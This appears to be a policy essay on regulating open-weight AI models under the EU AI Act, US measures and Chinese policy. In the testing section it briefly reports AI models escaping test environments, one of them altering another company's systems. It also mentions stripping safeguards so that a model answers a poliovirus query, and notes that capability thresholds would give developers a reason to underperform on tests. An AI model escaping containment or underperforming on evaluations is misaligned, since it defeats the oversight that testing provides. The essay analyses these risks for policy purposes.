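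The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts some open models from part of the rules. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", which roughly means one as capable as the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary model that qualifies as open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
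|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial tests, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made it safe. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation.

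It may need to use that power, because the threshold already misses capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with a little over half the threshold amount of computation. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, but the official text as of 27 July 2026 still gives 10²⁵.

A developer can also lose the exemption because of its licence. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines rule out restrictions based on the number of users and requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. DeepSeek's MIT licence easily meets these conditions. The Kimi K3 licence probably doesn't, because larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3's licence is less clear-cut. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions, and Z.ai calls its condition a security review, but the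 condition applies only to very large companies. A developer can check users' identities without losing the exemption, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The exemption removes the duty to tell the companies that use a model what it can and can't do, on the theory that an open model is already transparent. But Chae and colleagues found that many model cards contain very little about what the developer tested. A company can examine the weights itself, but few have the staff to do it.

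### A bank fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt fine-tunes GLM-5.2 on 200,000 old loan files. Each has 2,000 tokens, and the bank trains on them three times, which makes 1.2 billion tokens. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so at six operations per parameter per token the training takes

6 × 40 billion × 1.2 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

Under the guidelines, the bank becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the bank doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original took, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The bank's training uses less than 1 per cent of the lower limit (3.3 × 10²²). The bank would need to train on about 139 billion tokens of loan files to reach that limit.

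Very few companies will come close to the limit. Harvey's legal model, Tenet, took about 216,000 processor-hours, or 7.8 × 10²³ operations if each processor performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. Harvey would be over the limit only if Kimi K3 had taken less than 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is unlikely because the smaller Kimi K2.5 took more than twice that much computation.

A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company would also take on the systemic-risk duties for the new version. Keeping the model in-house would not necessarily avoid these duties, because the Commission counts a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. Lending decisions meet both conditions.

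The bank should also check whether the developer's terms clearly exclude the EU. If they do, and the bank builds the model into its own system, the guidelines treat the bank as the model's provider, even if it never changed the weights.

For this bank, how it uses the model matters much more than the fine-tuning. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the heaviest duties for those uses begin on 2 December 2027. The duties would apply equally if the bank rented a closed model. Pricing life and health insurance is also on the list. The insurer's sorter handles motor and household claims and sets no prices, so it is probably not covered, but the insurer should get legal advice before using the model to refuse claims.

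The one-third rule is convenient for businesses, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the rule spares "the vast majority of developers" from the provider's duties. But Guo and colleagues badly weakened models' refusals with 100 harmless examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* likewise says that some modifications that need little computation can substantially change a model's behaviour. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them in the meantime.

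### What the EU has enforced

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, 3 per cent of which is about $3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

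Later that month the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security and outside evaluation, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request does not mean that a company broke the law. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

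Staffing may limit what the Commission can do. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself and can, in extreme cases, order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model would probably remove only the provider's own service and download page, so most of the Act's value for open models comes from the duties that apply before release.

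### What the United States has done

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that White House officials told American developers on 4 August that the review would not cover open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American reports that the government might still review an open-weight model later if its abilities jumped. The White House had not published the review framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't check which models it covers.

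Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it took effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews for both open and closed models. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued that open models help both AI development and security. Neither company is neutral, because Anthropic competes with open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

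The federal government has paid more attention to where open models come from. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that Qwen powers its customer service agent. Three people described the idea to Reuters as a way to discourage Chinese models without restricting them. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

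Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had already opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI and sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said the government could sanction Chinese developers if they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. By November the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models, and one federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

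Congress was considering narrower bans for government work, described by Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software that relies on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban models from ten named Chinese developers at the Department of Defense. It would also cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

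Neither was law in mid-October, but both could still affect ordinary companies, because a software firm that hopes to sell to the government may not want to maintain a second product built on a different model.

The most forceful measure is a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to data centres abroad, which the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It adds restrictions for data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. Sellers and data centres must also check whether companies from those countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a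 licence. The department skipped the usual public consultation.

### What China has done

China's government treats open models as a national strength. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire describes the organization as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, and points out that it can also ration the models it spreads. The government's message is not entirely consistent. President Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, but the planning ministry has linked sharing to compliance systems.

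China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters in 2026 that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on stronger rules for disclosing risks, banning certain uses and preventing misuse, according to Tse and colleagues. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. Such a standard could shape what every large Chinese developer does before releasing a model, even if it began as a recommendation.

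Some researchers expect stricter limits. In July, after GLM-5.2 came out, Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might eventually find the strongest models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". Moonshot and Z.ai have since published stronger models. As far as anyone has reported, Z.ai itself decided to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks. A government order to hold back weights would be much better evidence that Chinese policy had changed.

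### The options side by side

| Option | What it reaches | What it misses | Main cost | If one country acts alone | Safety or rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Developers that want access to the market | Developers that stay away, later changes to the model | Delay, expert staff | Works partly | Safety |
| Capability thresholds | The strongest models | Weaker models that others improve | Frequent updating | Works partly | Safety |
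| Duties on hosting providers | Most business use, very large models | Private copies | Privacy, paperwork | Works for hosts in that country | Safety |
| Disclosure | Honest companies | Criminals | Low | Works | Depends on what companies disclose |
| Bans by country of origin | Law-abiding companies and state suppliers | Anyone who ignores the ban | Less choice, higher prices | Works only at home | Mostly rivalry, some security |
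| Chip controls | Training and running large models | Published weights, smuggled or rival chips | Lost sales, angry trading partners | Works only for a major chip supplier | Mostly rivalry |
| Liability | Companies with assets in the country | Criminals, many foreign developers | Fewer releases by small developers | Works partly | Safety |
| Stronger defences | Attacks made with any model | Attacks that come before the repairs | Money and staff | Works | Safety |

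### Tests and thresholds

The case for testing a model before release is stronger if its weights will be open, because the developer can't withdraw them later. The American programme instead reviews closed models and has an exemption for open ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the exemption covers that version, the government won't review it before release.

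MacCarthy also cites researchers who say that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Reuters found no known case of an agent running on a Chinese model escaping its operators' control, so the two accounts may rest on different definitions of escape.

Anybody can strip the safeguards out of a published model, and a common objection is that this makes tests pointless. Testing the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, answers this objection better than MacCarthy's reply that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. That reply is true but incomplete, because a closed developer can respond by blocking an account.

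A government can do much of its model testing without help from other countries. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without using Z.ai's service, but this was possible only because the weights were already public. To test a model before its weights are public, a government needs the developer's cooperation, and the best way to get it is to make access to a large market depend on it. MacCarthy therefore proposes that every model, foreign or domestic, should have to pass testing before companies can sell it in the United States.

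Thresholds determine which developers have to test their models. Training operations are easy to count, and a developer can predict the total before training starts, but Kimi K2.5 shows how quickly a threshold based on that count goes out of date. A threshold based on hacking or biology scores would track the danger more closely, but it would give developers a reason to do badly on the tests, and officials would have to keep replacing old tests. It makes sense to use computation to decide which models need a closer look, and measured ability to decide what happens next. The AI Act roughly follows this approach, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and hear evidence about one above it.

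The Act also covers later training fairly well. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep assessing a model with systemic risk as it improves. If GLM-5.2 had that status, Z.ai would have had to update its assessment after further training more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score. The duty would not extend to a criminal who did the same training in private.

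### Hosts, disclosure and liability

People who disagree about restricting open models often agree on enforcing rules through the companies that host them. MacCarthy, who wants to outlaw models that fail safety tests, would enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, also says that firms providing access are often best placed to act. A government could require these firms to identify their customers and to stop serving any version the government has found dangerous.

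These duties work best for models as large as Kimi K3, which most people can run only on rented hardware. They don't cover small models that run on a laptop. The United States has an advantage because Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve many customers abroad. A small country could regulate its own hosts, but their customers could easily switch to foreign ones.

Disclosure takes little effort, but the requirement under discussion in Washington would do little for safety. If Airbnb announces that it uses Qwen, its guests learn that Alibaba made the model, but not which version Airbnb runs or that American providers host it and keep the data separate. A company using a faulty American model would not have to disclose anything. A rule aimed at safety would require suppliers to tell their business customers which base model and version they use, whatever country the model comes from. Such a rule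 would have revealed the DeepSeek model inside Rakuten AI 3.0.

Liability lets victims make a developer, host or user pay for harm. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would use liability mainly as a tool of trade policy. Liability designed for safety would apply to any model and depend on what the company did wrong.

Governments would find it difficult to decide who should pay for harm done with an open model. For example, Z.ai might publish a model whose safeguards a stranger removes, and a criminal might then run it on processors rented from a cloud company to attack a hospital. The criminal is most to blame but may be impossible to find, and if Z.ai has to pay instead, developers could be paying for other people's crimes. If a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 million judgment against the developer, the expected cost is $500,000.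 That is about half a per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but it could stop a university group from publishing at all. A narrower rule would make developers liable for skipping reasonable tests and hosts liable for ignoring specific warnings. Both would then have a reason to be careful without being liable for all misuse.

### Bans and chips

A ban on Chinese models makes the most sense for military and other sensitive government systems, because a defence ministry has more reason than an insurer to expect a backdoor. But the Senate's definition of a derivative would be hard to enforce. Officials can't tell by comparing weights that somebody distilled a model from Qwen, so they would depend on suppliers to tell the truth.

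A wider ban would initially set American users of open-weight models back by about three months, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. The safety gain would be small if criminals kept using the banned models. MacCarthy compares this objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and says governments ban many things that criminals still get. A ban could make a very large model harder to find and run. But the comparison is weaker for models that fit on a home computer, because people can copy weights for almost nothing, unlike guns. A ban based on origin would also leave an equally capable American model available to the same criminals.

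Just Security argues that restricting American open models probably wouldn't slow China's progress, and that countries and universities that need open models would turn to Chinese ones. If safety is the goal, two countries that publish models of similar strength need similar limits. Otherwise, the stricter country mostly loses customers. MacCarthy thinks the US and China could agree on narrow, technical problems such as biological weapons, as they already cooperate against online scams. The two countries were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026.

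Export controls on the weights themselves face a more basic problem. The June order worked because Anthropic could switch off its models, but a developer can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. It would have to check every customer's identity before the download, which would end open access, as a separate essay in Just Security points out. The checks also wouldn't address domestic misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

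Chips are one such chokepoint, because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Controls on chips can slow the next Chinese model, but they don't affect weights that are already public, and they weaken as Huawei's chips improve or smugglers get better. US officials have accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the controls lengthen the capability lag by a few months, defenders get those months too, so the controls have some safety value even though rivalry is the main reason for them. A chip shortage could also lead Chinese developers to stop publishing their best models.

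### Stronger defences

A government can also strengthen defences against attacks. It could pay to replace old hospital software, help small organisations install updates, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders. These measures help against attackers whether they use an open model, a closed model or no model. They work in one country without other countries' agreement, and they don't require officials to predict which release will be dangerous.

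The NCSC's finding that ordinary security work would stop nearly all current attacks supports investing in defence, at least for now. But defences may improve too slowly, because a hospital can take years to replace its systems, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months. Defence alone is also not enough in biology, where a single failure could be catastrophic. For hacking, it looks like the best value of the eight options, partly because the money would be well spent even if open models added little risk.

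### Who should hold the strongest models?

The most serious argument against restricting open weights is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies have the strongest models, they and their governments decide who can use them, for what and at what price. Customers in other countries had no say in the US government order that shut down Fable 5 in June, though the government may have had good reasons for it.

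Research would suffer too. Guo and colleagues' work on weakened refusals, for example, required looking inside the network, which an API doesn't allow. Without the weights, outside scientists would have to trust more of what developers say about their own products. Tse and colleagues add that open models let people adapt AI to smaller languages that a commercial developer might ignore. Most countries will never train a leading model, so without open ones they would depend on a few foreign suppliers.

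Open weights don't remove that dependence completely. Only a few organisations can afford to train the next model, and they can stop publishing at any time. A country that has built its public services on Qwen can keep the version it has, but it needs Alibaba or another developer to release a better one. Publishing also empowers criminals along with everyone else, and Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced criminals to benefit most from the largest models.

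The strongest case for restriction is that a bad release is permanent, while a three-month delay loses only three months of benefits. Most victims of a bad release would also have had no say in it. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone but not that the instructions would have worked.

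A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that a model would make a disaster possible, D the cost of the disaster, q the chance that tests would reveal the danger, and s the chance that somebody else will soon publish an equally dangerous model anyway. A delay of m months, each costing B in lost benefits, is worthwhile if

p × q × (1 − s) × D > m × B

Suppose a three-month delay costs $1 billion a month, the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the tests have an even chance of finding the danger, and s is 80 per cent. These numbers are invented. The delay is then worthwhile if p is above 3 per cent. If the other leading developers agreed to wait too, s would fall to zero and the threshold for p would fall to 0.6 per cent. People can reasonably disagree about a delay if they differ on how large p is or whether a rival will publish regardless. The formula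 also leaves out the harm from concentrated power, which is hard to put in dollars but could last much longer than three months.

Governments can reduce that downside by limiting a restriction to the few strongest models, publishing the criteria, letting independent researchers study the weights under supervision, and setting a date when the restriction ends unless officials justify it again. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system along these lines, in which a developer opens a model further as the evidence of safety improves. The EU's guidelines already include some protection against arbitrary decisions. Before rejecting a developer's case against classification, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The White House has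 kept the American framework secret, so the public can't see whether it offers comparable protection.
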